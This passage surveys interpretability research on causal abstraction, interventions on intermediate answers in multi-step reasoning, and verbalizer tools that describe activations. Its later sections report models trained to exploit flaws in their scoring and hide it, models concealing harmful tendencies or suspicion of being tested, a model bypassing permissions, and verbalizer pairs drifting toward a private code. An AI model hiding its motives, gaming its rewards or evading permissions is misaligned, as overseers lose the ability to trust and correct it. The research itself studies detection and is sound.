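Rischel and Weichwald's bound uses the largest error over all interventions. No experiment on a language model can try them all, so researchers usually report the average error over a sample. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (July 2026) prove a bound for such averages in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*.

They compare distributions by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The error of an abstraction is the average of this distance over interventions. For a network, a country algorithm and a continent algorithm, the bound is

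error(network to continent) ≤ error(network to country) + error(country to continent).

If the network matches the country algorithm without error, the joined error equals the error of the second abstraction.

The bound requires compatible interventions in the three tests, because an average error can be small even when the error on a rare intervention is large. Suppose the first abstraction covers 100 equally frequent countries and fails only for Egypt, where the network always gives a European capital. Its average error is 1%, and the second abstraction has no error. If the joined abstraction is tested only on Egypt, its error is 100%, although the two separate errors add up to 1%.

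The conditions for compatibility depend on where the test starts. If the researcher starts with interventions on the network and translates them upwards, the translated interventions must occur with the same frequencies as in the test of the second abstraction. If she starts with the simplest algorithm and works downwards, the interventions she reaches at each level must have the same frequencies as in the separate tests. Going down in two steps must also produce the same mix of network interventions as going down directly.

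Sampling evenly at every level doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the prompts cover twelve sites, nine in Peru and three in Egypt. If the swapped-in sites are sampled evenly, the country is Peru 75% of the time, but if countries are sampled evenly, it is Peru half the time. Sampling evenly at both levels works if every country has the same number of sites. When working upwards, the researcher can translate the interventions from the first test and reuse them in the second.

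The measures from 2023 also obey the triangle inequality when whole abstractions are stacked, although Méloux and colleagues present this bound as an advantage over them. Zennaro and colleagues' counterexample concerns links inside one abstraction, which the new bound doesn't cover.

A weaker bound holds for the Kullback–Leibler divergence if the second step never changes a probability by more than a known factor. The excess over the sum is then at most 2 × t × α, where t is the total variation distance between P and Q, and α is the largest absolute value of ln(Q(x)/R(x)). In the air-conditioner example, t is 0.22 and α is 4.6, so the bound is 2.0, while the actual excess is 0.91.

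### Measuring the joined link directly

Unless a researcher can show that one of these conditions holds, she should change the first quantity and measure the last. Two strong links are a good reason to run that experiment but can't replace it. To test whether a head in a lower layer affects the answer by changing the country, she would change the head and record both the country and the answer in the same run. If the country changes and the answer doesn't, the two links can't be joined.

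The end-to-end result doesn't replace the separate links either. In one of Méloux and colleagues' controlled experiments, an input x determines two quantities independently:

m = 2x + 1 and y = 3x + 2.

Suppose a model computes m = 2x + 1 and y = 3x + 2, each directly from x. A false explanation claims that x affects y through m, with y = 1.5m + 0.5. This formula gives the right y for every x, since 1.5(2x + 1) + 0.5 = 3x + 2. Changing x changes both m and y, but setting m to another value while holding x fixed leaves y unchanged, so m has no effect on y. In the landmark task, the researcher would also need to change the head while holding the country at its original value. If the answer still changes, at least part of the head's effect doesn't pass through the country.

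Direct tests can miss rare failures. If a claimed relation fails for 1% of interventions, a tester needs about 300 random interventions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Méloux and colleagues studied this problem using small transformers built to run a known sorting program. They tested a false explanation of the program that was wrong only when the first item was the smallest. Longer sequences made that case rarer, and the number of interventions needed to detect the error grew roughly in proportion to the length.

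## Experiments that follow an intermediate answer to the output

On some tasks, researchers know the intermediate answer in advance, so they can look for it in the activations, change it there, and check whether the final answer changes to match. Most studies do only some of these steps and infer what the others would show.

### Candidate countries and candidate answers

In *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024) tested four open models on 6,547 two-step questions about celebrities' birthplaces. The models were two sizes of Llama-2, one Llama-3 and one Mistral. One of the 14 question types asks for the calling code of the country where a person was born, so the country is the intermediate variable.

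To read a layer, Shalev and colleagues applied the model's final scoring matrix to that layer's activations and kept the scores for 117 countries. They then used linear regression to predict the model's final scores for the possible answers:

answer scores at the last layer ≈ Q × country scores at a middle layer.

The matrix Q depends on the type of question but not on the person. The researchers fitted it on four-fifths of the questions and tested it on the rest, repeating this with different splits until every question had been used for testing.

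From about two-thirds of the way up the models, the country scores explained more than half of the variance in the answer scores, on average. For calling codes in Llama-2-13B, the country scores at layer 25 explained 86% of the variance in the scores for the first digit. In the middle layers, the country scores also predicted the answer scores better than the candidate answers' own scores at those layers did.

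Shalev and colleagues conclude that the model carries several candidate countries forward at once. The ten highest-scoring countries and the ten matching answers tended to rank in the same order. They argue that this is hard to explain if the model retrieves the country and the calling code separately from the person's name.

They also applied the matrices fitted on real celebrities to 1,400 questions about 100 invented people. The country scores still explained more than 30% of the variance on average, and 61% for calling codes. An invented person has no country of birth, so V has no true value on these questions and only the link between the reading and the output can be measured.

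That link is statistical, and Shalev and colleagues say they did not show direct causality. An Italian-sounding name might raise the scores of Italy and of its calling code by separate routes, and the regression would give the same result. The matching order could also arise this way if a name suggested several countries to different degrees. Shalev and colleagues do cite some earlier causal evidence from two 2024 studies, by Yang and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, in which editing activations to make the intermediate answer more probable also affected the final answer.

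### Which entity becomes readable first

If a model works in steps, its intermediate entities should become readable before its answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* tested this on real-world questions with two to four steps. It read activations with Patchscopes, which copies an activation into a placeholder in another prompt and lets the model continue the text. The paper treated the entities in that continuation as the reading.

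On two-step questions that Llama 3-8B answered correctly, the intermediate entity first became readable at layer 4.6 on average, at the end of the subject's name. The answer became readable at layer 10.1, at the end of the question. On four-step questions, the answer became readable at layer 4.2, before the first intermediate entity at layer 5.6. In GPT-J-6B, the first intermediate entity in four-step questions still came before the answer, at layer 5.4, and the answer followed at layer 9.5.

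In the paper's explanation, lower layers recall many related facts at once, some several steps ahead, and attention in the upper layers selects among them. But Patchscopes runs part of the model on the copied activation, and this run might complete a step that the original run had not taken. An early reading of the answer is therefore weak evidence that the model skipped the intermediate entity.

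The paper's intervention doesn't settle this either. The paper replaced one activation at a time with its value from a run in which noise had corrupted the subject's name, then measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. This noise damages everything the activation holds about the subject, so a fall shows that the position matters but doesn't show that the intermediate entity matters.

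Training also affects when a fact becomes readable. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) studied networks that apply the same group of layers several times. They trained the networks on invented biographies and measured how many bits about a person's employer, birth city and other attributes could be read after each loop. In networks with four loops, the amount readable reached 95% of its final value halfway through the loops when the biographies covered 20,000 people, but only 94% of the way through when they covered 100,000. They then trained networks to answer after every loop, with a separate readout for each, and nearly all the information was readable after the first loop. So a fact becoming readable late doesn't show that a network of this kind needs that many layers to retrieve it.

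### Swapping the intermediate entity

In the most complete test, from the same study, Massoli and colleagues used looped networks that Kohli and colleagues had trained on invented facts. Each query gives a starting entity and a list of relations, and the network must follow the whole chain. Training rewards only the last entity, and the intermediate ones never appear in the query.

Linear probes detected the intermediate entities in the order of the chain. In a network trained with six loops, earlier entities stayed readable after later ones had appeared, but they faded in a network trained with varying numbers of loops.

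The researchers then used ten-step chains that the six-loop network had not seen in training. At one token position, they replaced only the part of the activation that the probe used to identify the current entity. The replacement came from a chain with a different starting entity but the same remaining relations. Within one more loop, the next entities changed to those of the other chain, and the final answer also changed. As a control, the researchers swapped random parts of the activation.

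Another control took the replacement from a chain that had reached the same entity through a different relation. This swap should change nothing if the replaced part holds only the entity, and the network kept its original answer in over 99.5% of cases. The two kinds of swap show that later steps depend on the entity the probe reads and hardly at all on how the network reached it. However, the network has a vocabulary of only 217 tokens and was trained only on these chains, while a language model trained on ordinary text has many more ways to associate a ruin directly with a capital.

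*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) swapped whole vectors in a model that reasons between question and answer in vectors instead of words. The task was to update a state three times. The researchers paired prompts that had the same last input but different states after the second update, and therefore different answers. They copied the activation from one prompt into the other at a single position:

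| Position of the swap | Answer changed | Answer became the other prompt's |
|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the reasoning | 98.7% | 90.1% |
| First reasoning vector | 97.5% | 80.1% |
| Second reasoning vector | 91.0% | 71.5% |

By the fifth reasoning vector, only 0.5% of swaps changed the answer to the other prompt's, so the model no longer used the second state there. The two columns differ at the second reasoning vector because 19.5% of swaps produced an answer that belonged to neither prompt, which means they disrupted the computation without redirecting it. Each swap replaced a whole vector, so it would also have transferred the final answer if the model had already worked it out.

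*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reduced this problem in a model that answers questions about pictures. In one question, the model saw a Canadian flag and had to work out the country, then the capital, then a fact about the capital. The researchers excluded the words of the final answer when choosing which components to change. Changing the components related to the country switched the answer from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". Across 40 such questions, changing the country alone could redirect the answer, but changing both the country and the capital gave better control. One would expect this if some activations already held the original capital at the time of the intervention.

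### The same entity in a different form

A model can know both facts needed for a two-step question and still fail to combine them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) tested whether the second step can use an entity's representation from another context. It replaced the intermediate entity's layer 5 activation in a two-step question with the same entity's activation from a one-step question, then checked whether the answer stayed correct. It repeated this test throughout training and compared the results with the model's accuracy on two-step questions. The paper concludes that models learn to combine facts as their representations of an entity in different contexts gradually come to match.

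A probe trained on both contexts could miss this problem, because it could read Peru from either activation even if the model's second step worked with only one of them. The looped network's 99.5% result shows that it largely avoided the problem, since the entity had nearly the same effect whichever route had led to it.

The mismatch can be much worse between two models. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, trained a linear map from the activations of Pythia-160M to those of the larger Pythia-410M. Once rescaled to length 1, the translated activations had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the larger model's own, and explained 88% of their variance. Zhang and Xin then inserted them at one layer while the larger model answered 396 questions that required several steps:

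| What the larger model received | Answers containing the right word or phrase |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 8.8% |
| Its own activations, copied back | 8.8% |
| Translated activations, added weakly | 9.3% |
| A blend of its own and translated activations | 4.9% |
| Translated activations in place of its own, rescaled | 0.8% |
| Translated activations from the wrong question | 0.6% |
| Random vectors of the usual length | 0% |

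The half-point gain from weak addition is within the margin of error. The experiment had little chance of showing a benefit, because the larger model already had the full question and rarely answered it. A text message from the smaller model didn't help either, giving 8.3%.

Replacing the larger model's activations with translated ones damaged its output. The translated vectors had an average length of 0.85, compared with 68.7 for the larger model's own, but rescaling them repaired almost none of the damage. Translated activations from the right question did about as badly as those from the wrong one. The later layers may depend on differences between prompts that make up only a small part of the vector, such as the 12% of variance that the map failed to explain. Zhang and Xin measured similarity over whole activations, so their score doesn't show whether the intermediate answer survived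 translation.

### Counts that networks store or recompute

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained small networks on a counting task. Each network sees between 1 and 20 demonstration tokens, then a signal, and must produce the same number of response tokens and stop. No token in the training data stands for a number. An obvious algorithm for this task is to keep a single count, add 1 for each demonstration token, subtract 1 for each response token, and stop at zero.

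Recurrent networks pass a single vector from each token to the next. Grant and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which learns the directions to swap, and found that an algorithm with a single count matched these networks better than one with separate counts for demonstrations and responses. But swaps failed more often when the counts were large or far apart, so the network's count behaves more like a position on a scale than an exact number.

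A reading can be misleading even when it follows a variable closely. In one recurrent network, two of the 20 neurons followed the count closely, but when researchers copied both neurons' values from another sequence, the network produced the predicted number of responses in only 39.9% of cases, and its errors had no consistent pattern. In a network of the same size, swapping a single learned direction that combined all the neurons produced the predicted number in 82.6% of cases.

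The result was less clear when demonstrations and responses used the same token. Rotations then matched poorly, while more flexible linear maps exceeded 95% for both the one-count and two-count algorithms. Since the single count is the difference between the other two, a linear map can convert one description into the other. Grant and colleagues therefore don't conclude that these networks keep a separate count.

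Transformers solved the task without keeping a running count. Grant and colleagues replaced the whole vector at one position, after the first layer, with a vector from another sequence. In 96.4% of cases, this did not change the network's output. A transformer can look back at every earlier token, so it doesn't need to store the total. It also couldn't have updated a total token by token, because each update would require another attention layer and these networks had only two.

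The transformers recomputed the total at each step, in effect adding 1 for every demonstration token and subtracting 1 for every response. In a simplified one-layer network, the researchers could shift the stopping point with 100% accuracy by adding the contribution of one extra token to the attention sum. They also swapped the values of individual input tokens in the two-layer networks. The outcome matched the summing algorithm's prediction in 80.0% of cases, and in 93.5% when blank tokens in the training sequences prevented the network from using position as a substitute for number.

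An algorithm that keeps a running count would predict these transformers' answers on ordinary inputs just as well, and only the swap shows that it is the wrong explanation. The finding applies to networks with too few layers to update a count. Grant and colleagues note that a language model that writes out its reasoning can instead store a running result in its own text and read it back.

### Sub-answers in written arithmetic

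In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) asked whether models work out intermediate answers before they start writing or while they write. A typical problem is "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Three worked examples in the prompt showed the model how to write the steps, including "B = 5" and "A = 1 + 5", before giving the answer 6.

The researchers trained a separate linear probe for every token position, layer and variable, on 10,000 problems. No sum in the 2,000 test problems had appeared in the training problems, so the probes couldn't succeed by memorising sums. The table gives the best accuracy at any position, across nine models:

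| Value | While reading the problem | While writing the solution |
|---|---|---|
| B, which needs one addition | 29% to 67% | 95% to 100% |
| A, which needs two | 18% to 26% | 93% to 100% |

For A, the probes for five of the nine models scored exactly 17.8% before the model began writing, which suggests that they were just predicting the most common digit. During writing, accuracy generally rose a few tokens before the value appeared in the text, so the probes weren't only detecting a digit that the model had already written.

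Kudo and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5-7B uses the value of B that a probe can partly read before the model starts writing. They replaced all the activations for one equation, four layers at a time, with those from a different problem. Replacing the activations for "B = 2 + 3" in the problem had almost no effect on the value the model later wrote for B, but replacing those for the same equation in the written solution did change it. The early reading may come from the probe itself, which could get some sums right by combining the two digits if the activation encodes them in a simple way.

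When the activations where the model had written "B = 5" were replaced, the 5 in "A = 1 + 5" changed to match. It did not follow the activations at the addition just before "B = 5". The model therefore read back the stored value instead of recomputing it, unlike the counting transformers. But replacing every activation at "B = 5" is close to rewriting the digit, so the test shows more clearly that the model depends on the written step than that it depends on a separate internal value.

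Kudo and colleagues also included problems with an unneeded variable, C. Probes on Qwen2.5-7B never read C with more than 44% accuracy. Before writing began, however, probes on the same model reached only 48% for B, which it did need, and probes on Qwen2.5-32B reached 64% for C and 63% for B. The large difference appears only once the model writes out B and leaves out C. The similar accuracies before writing weaken the researchers' suggestion that the model may avoid computing what it doesn't need.

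*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) describes a similar test for chains of invented facts. It patches in activations from a run in which one stated step names a different entity. A step counts as load-bearing only if the patch changes the answer to the one the new entity implies. Any other change counts as disruption. Patching at random positions measures how often the answer changes for unrelated reasons.

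### Links measured and links inferred

The joined claim is that the output depends on the intermediate value that a reading shows. The studies differ in how much of the activation they changed to test it:

| Study | Statistical link | Intervention on the activation | Joined claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shalev and colleagues | Country scores with answer scores | None | Inferred |
| *Layer-Order Inversion* | Entities with activations | Noise from a corrupted subject | Inferred for the entity |
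| Massoli and colleagues | Entities with activations | Swap of the part the probe reads | Held |
| *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* | Second state with activations | Swap of a whole vector | Supported at early positions |
| Grant and colleagues, recurrent network | Count with two neurons | Swap of those neurons | Mostly failed |
| Grant and colleagues, transformers | Count with correct behaviour | Swap of a whole vector | Failed for a stored count |
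| Kudo and colleagues | Sub-answers with activations | Swap of all activations for an equation | Supported for written steps, not for the problem text |
| Zhang and Xin | Translated with native activations | Replacement by translated activations | Failed for the translated state |

The clearest success, by Massoli and colleagues, is also the only intervention in the table limited to what a trained probe reads. The failed whole-vector swap in the transformers is more conclusive than the whole-vector swaps that worked, because if replacing everything at a position leaves the output unchanged, no part of that vector can hold a count that the network later uses.

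### Readable steps and wrong answers

Averages over many questions can hide cases where the intermediate answer is readable but the final answer is wrong. *Layer-Order Inversion* gives a related figure, the share of questions a model got wrong although it could answer each step separately:

| Model | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Llama 3-8B | 41% | 59% | 59% |

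A model can know every fact a longer question needs and still get it wrong. These percentages don't show whether the intermediate entity was readable when the model failed, because the model may not have recalled a fact it knew.

Kudo and colleagues also tested a version of their task where Qwen2.5-7B had to answer without writing the steps. The model answered 77.8% of the problems correctly, and the best probe read the sub-answer B correctly on 79.2%. Probe scores were lower in this version, which they take as a sign that a model that can't solve a problem may not hold a readable sub-answer either.

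If the two percentages describe the same problems, B was readable but the answer wrong on between 1.4% and 22.2% of them, and the answer was right despite B being misread on between 0% and 20.8%. Comparing the reading with the answer on each problem would show how often each case occurred.

When Llama3.2-3B made mistakes in its written solutions, the probe had often read the correct value at an earlier token. For example, the model wrote 0 in a problem where B was 4. Kudo and colleagues suggest that the activations may represent computed digits and digits from the problem in neighbouring directions, so that the model confuses them, but they did not test this explanation.

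## Readings given in words and what they tell a reader

A probe trained to identify countries can output only the countries in its training labels. Other tools return free text by passing the activation to a second language model, called a decoder or verbalizer, which describes it or answers a question about it. A person or another model then uses this text to explain what the first model did or to predict what it will do next.

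### How a model learns to describe an activation

Patchscopes copies an activation into another prompt and needs no training. *Activation Oracles* (2025) instead trains a copy of the model to accept activations as part of its input and answer questions about them. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the usual training data combine questions about conversations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and tasks that involve predicting the text just before or after the activations.

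*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?", using activations from a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way up the model. It compares the oracle's scores for "evaluation" and "deployment", and repeats the question with the options reversed in case the oracle favours whichever comes last.

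Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do without a question. They train two copies of the model together. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a short description, and the reconstructor turns the description back into an activation ĥ. Both learn to make ĥ close to h, and the measure of success is

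fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

This measure does not require readable text, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation. This gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Joint training, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original writing style, then raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

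### A rhyme that the model had not yet written

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The second line ended in "rabbit".

To test whether this plan affected the rhyme, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ between the two results, and added it to the model's activation at the line break:

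h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖.

With a large enough α, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier work had located the planning.

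The word "rabbit" was not in the prompt, but a reader could guess it from the carrot and the rhyme. The edited text also contained "mouse", so the added vector may simply have promoted that word.

Another experiment avoided the second problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula rewarding even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference between the original and edited versions. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after steering with a random vector, even though the edit did not change the words "odd" or "even". However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model. The reward formula was also visible in the transcript.

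### Where a correct description can come from

If a decoder receives an activation from the Machu Picchu prompt and outputs "Peru", the model under study may have computed the country. But the activation may encode only the ruin's name, and the decoder, itself a language model, may have added the country from its own training. Testing on new ruins exposes a probe that has memorised its training examples, but it can't distinguish these two cases if the decoder's training also covered the new ruins.

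Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information privileged if inspecting a model's internal states reveals it and prompting the model does not. They tested decoders on six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency, and compared them with the same language model reading the original text:

| What the answering model received | Llama 3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
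|---|---|---|
| All activations from one layer, after training as a decoder | 64% | 61% |
| One activation, with Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| The original text and no activations | 64% | 68% |

On average, the decoders did no better than a model with no access to activations, so a high score on these questions is not evidence of privileged information. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from layer 15 activations. An ordinary Llama model that saw only this reconstruction again averaged 64%. *Building Better Activation Oracles* uses the term "text-inversion confound" for this problem, in which a decoder can recover the prompt from the activations and answer from the recovered text.

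Li and colleagues then taught the model under study facts that the decoder did not know, by training it on biographies of invented people. The trained decoder named the correct country 72% of the time when a person's name suggested the answer, but only 3% of the time after the researchers shuffled the facts so that names no longer helped. Decoders given activations from the model that had learned the shuffled facts matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones. Decoders scored zero when the facts themselves were invented.

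In the reverse test, only the decoder had learned the invented facts about people. A faithful decoder should have scored zero, because the model under study had not learned them. The trained decoder scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the kind of fact, compared with 15% to 33% in a similar test where both models had learned the facts.

The decoder may have failed partly because the activations held little readable information about these people. In the test where both models knew the facts, a linear probe averaged only 25% accuracy on questions with up to ten possible answers. The reverse test doesn't depend on how much information the activations held, and it is the clearest evidence that the decoder was using its own knowledge.

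Li and colleagues suggest testing decoders on inputs where the two models would give different answers. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) instead keeps the list of possible descriptions fixed, swaps in a different activation, and checks whether their ranking changes. A change would show that the reading depends on the activation, although the cause could still be the text that the activation encodes.

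### Enough detail to rebuild an activation

A description that lets the reconstructor rebuild an activation must carry some information about it. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that such a description can still be wrong about what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet linear probes classified the same activations better than the decoder did.

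Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their descriptions often contain false details. For example, the description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than specifics, and when they recurred at several token positions. On average, deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether an individual claim was true.

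A verbalizer and reconstructor might also develop a private code. Shuffling the descriptions, paraphrasing them or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the exact wording mattered little. But a false statement can still serve as a signal after translation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that, in an artificial setting where the researchers knew the facts, verbalizer and reconstructor pairs came to rely on false wording to rebuild activations.

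### What a description adds to the transcript

A person investigating a model usually has the transcript, meaning the prompt and the model's response. The description is useful to that person only if it improves on what the transcript already provides. Let T be the transcript, R the description, and C whether a certain edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. For a class F of readers, the gain is

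I_F(R→C|T) = S_F(C|T) − S_F(C|T,R).

This comparison is the same as in conditional probing, except that the baseline is the transcript and a reader replaces the probe. The data processing inequality gives no useful bound here, because the activation may identify the whole prompt.

If the reader knows the model, the ordinary mutual information between C and the description R, given the transcript T, is zero. The transcript determines the activations, and the description depends only on those activations and the decoder's random sampling. With a copy of the model and unlimited time, the reader could work out from the transcript everything the description reveals about C, so the description can help only by making that information easier to use. If the reader doesn't know what training has put into the model, the description can also add information about C that the reader couldn't get from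 the transcript, and I(C;R|T) can be above zero.

A real reader may fall short of the best one in the class, and can even do worse with the description than without it.

### Behaviours explained by editing the prompt

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) measured the gain on behaviours that nobody had planted. They built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which finds unexpected behaviour in a model and tests possible causes by changing the prompt.

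The main evaluation used 30 responses from Google's Gemma-3-27B to each of 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged unexpected behaviours that occurred in at least 30% of responses. An agent based on the same model then ran about 10 to 15 experiments on each behaviour, each time editing the prompt, collecting 30 new responses and measuring how often the behaviour occurred. A separate model judged every response with the same yes-or-no question, so the rates were comparable.

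In one case, Gemma had to explain a script with a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first input, rounds down and adds the second. For the inputs 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma wrongly gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the inputs a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. The agent concluded that names suggesting a range had caused the error.

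A judge kept only explanations that the experiments supported well, but these could still be partly wrong or omit other causes, so Karvonen and colleagues used the measured effects of the edits as ground truth. Each test item was a claim that an edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They counted the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The false claims were plausible, since the agent had chosen to test them.

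The researchers removed claims whose causes were vague, whose edits changed several things at once, or whose results did not recur. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma, 682 of them true.

### No gain from reading activations

Another agent read each transcript and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some versions of this agent could also call one of three tools up to five times. The activation oracle answered questions about a chosen part of the transcript. The natural language autoencoder described activations at up to 32 positions per call, and the sparse autoencoder listed and labeled the 15 most active features at each of up to 32 positions.

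The scores below give the chance that an agent assigns a higher probability to a random true claim than to a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5:

| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

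No tool helped any of the agents, and two of the tools made Gemini considerably worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B. Changing the number of calls or positions didn't help Opus, nor did an overnight search by another Claude model for better instructions.

The agents made some use of the tools. In one case, Gemma had been asked for a small model to build a chatbot with and had recommended MiniLM, which cannot generate text. The agent was judging the claim that adding an explicit requirement to reply in natural language would change the recommendation. The descriptions did not mention that MiniLM cannot generate text, so the agent correctly lowered its probability for the claim from 0.50 to 0.25.

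In another case, Gemma filled in the name of a Twitch channel, "xqc", that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions referred to famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the agent's confidence that changing the default would matter fell from 0.56 to 0.32, and it got the claim wrong.

Karvonen and colleagues looked for the reason in the autoencoder's descriptions. These usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit changed, but stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Predictions from these clues alone scored 0.60 on this subset, compared with 0.77 for predictions from the transcript. Adding the clues to the transcript-based prediction raised its score by 0.001. The descriptions therefore carried information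 about the outcome, but almost none beyond what the agent could get from the transcript.

Supporters of these tools often recommend them for suggesting hypotheses rather than testing them. Karvonen and colleagues asked older Claude models to guess four causes that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found with their descriptions, giving the models only an account of the behaviour. For each cause, the models' first three guesses included the right answer in at least 60% of attempts. This weakens the claim that the descriptions supplied ideas nobody would otherwise have had, though they can still help researchers notice a behaviour in a large collection of transcripts.

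Direct access to its own internal states did not give a model an advantage either. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were trained to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as the other model predicted its own. Earlier studies with simpler tasks had given mixed results.

CHIVE tests causes that appear in the transcript and that a researcher can change by editing the prompt. It provides little evidence about hidden variables, such as an aim the model acquired in training. It excludes steering and patching because those experiments would come close to measuring the answer instead of predicting it. Tools that trace computation through a network's weights might do better, and so might improved decoders. Nobody knows the highest score an agent could reach without running the experiments.

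Anthropic uses such tools in its model safety reports to support claims, for example that a model viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this claim is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them without that view. They conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive until an intervention supports them.

### Facts that the transcript lacks

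Decoders have done better at finding secrets that researchers trained into a model. In one test of activation oracles, researchers trained a model to conceal a word. Investigators can recover the word by reading the activation at the start of the model's reply and looking for concepts that appear nowhere in the conversation. The oracles were not trained on activations from such models, so they could not have learned the secret in training. Recovering the word is therefore stronger evidence of privileged information than a correct answer about Peru.

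Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a harder case, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide that it was doing so. An agent given the decoder's descriptions of the model's activations could find this motive without seeing the training data. They had not reliably observed this with earlier tools. But they had built the decoder from the same trained model, so it had already learned from the documents describing the flaws, and some of the descriptions may have come from its weights instead of the activations. The activations probably contributed too, because decoders for a later layer never mentioned the scoring system.

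The same team looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions suggested this in more than 5% of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10, no response stated the suspicion. Steering the model towards or away from the idea of being tested moved the measure as expected. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing only the artificial style of the prompt could respond in the same way, so the evidence doesn't establish that the model believed it was being tested.

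The word lists in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* avoid part of the problem with decoders. For each layer ℓ, the method averages over 1,000 prompts how a small change in the activation affects the final layer, at the same position and later ones. The result is a matrix J, and the reading of an activation h is

softmax(W · norm(Jh)),

where W is the model's own scoring matrix and norm rescales the vector. After the averaging, the method applies the same matrix to every prompt, so it has much less scope than a language model to add facts of its own.

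During safety tests, the word lists sometimes contained words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the corresponding parts of the activations, the model sometimes showed harmful tendencies that it had otherwise concealed. This intervention links the reading to behaviour. But a reader might suspect from the transcript alone that a scenario was invented, so the result doesn't show how much the word list adds.

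Anthropic's experiment replacing a sport the model had silently chosen comes closer to meeting both requirements, because the replacement changed the model's report and nothing in the text had indicated the model's choice. The method suits this case because the hidden fact is a single common word. In its basic form, the method covers only concepts that fit in one token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.
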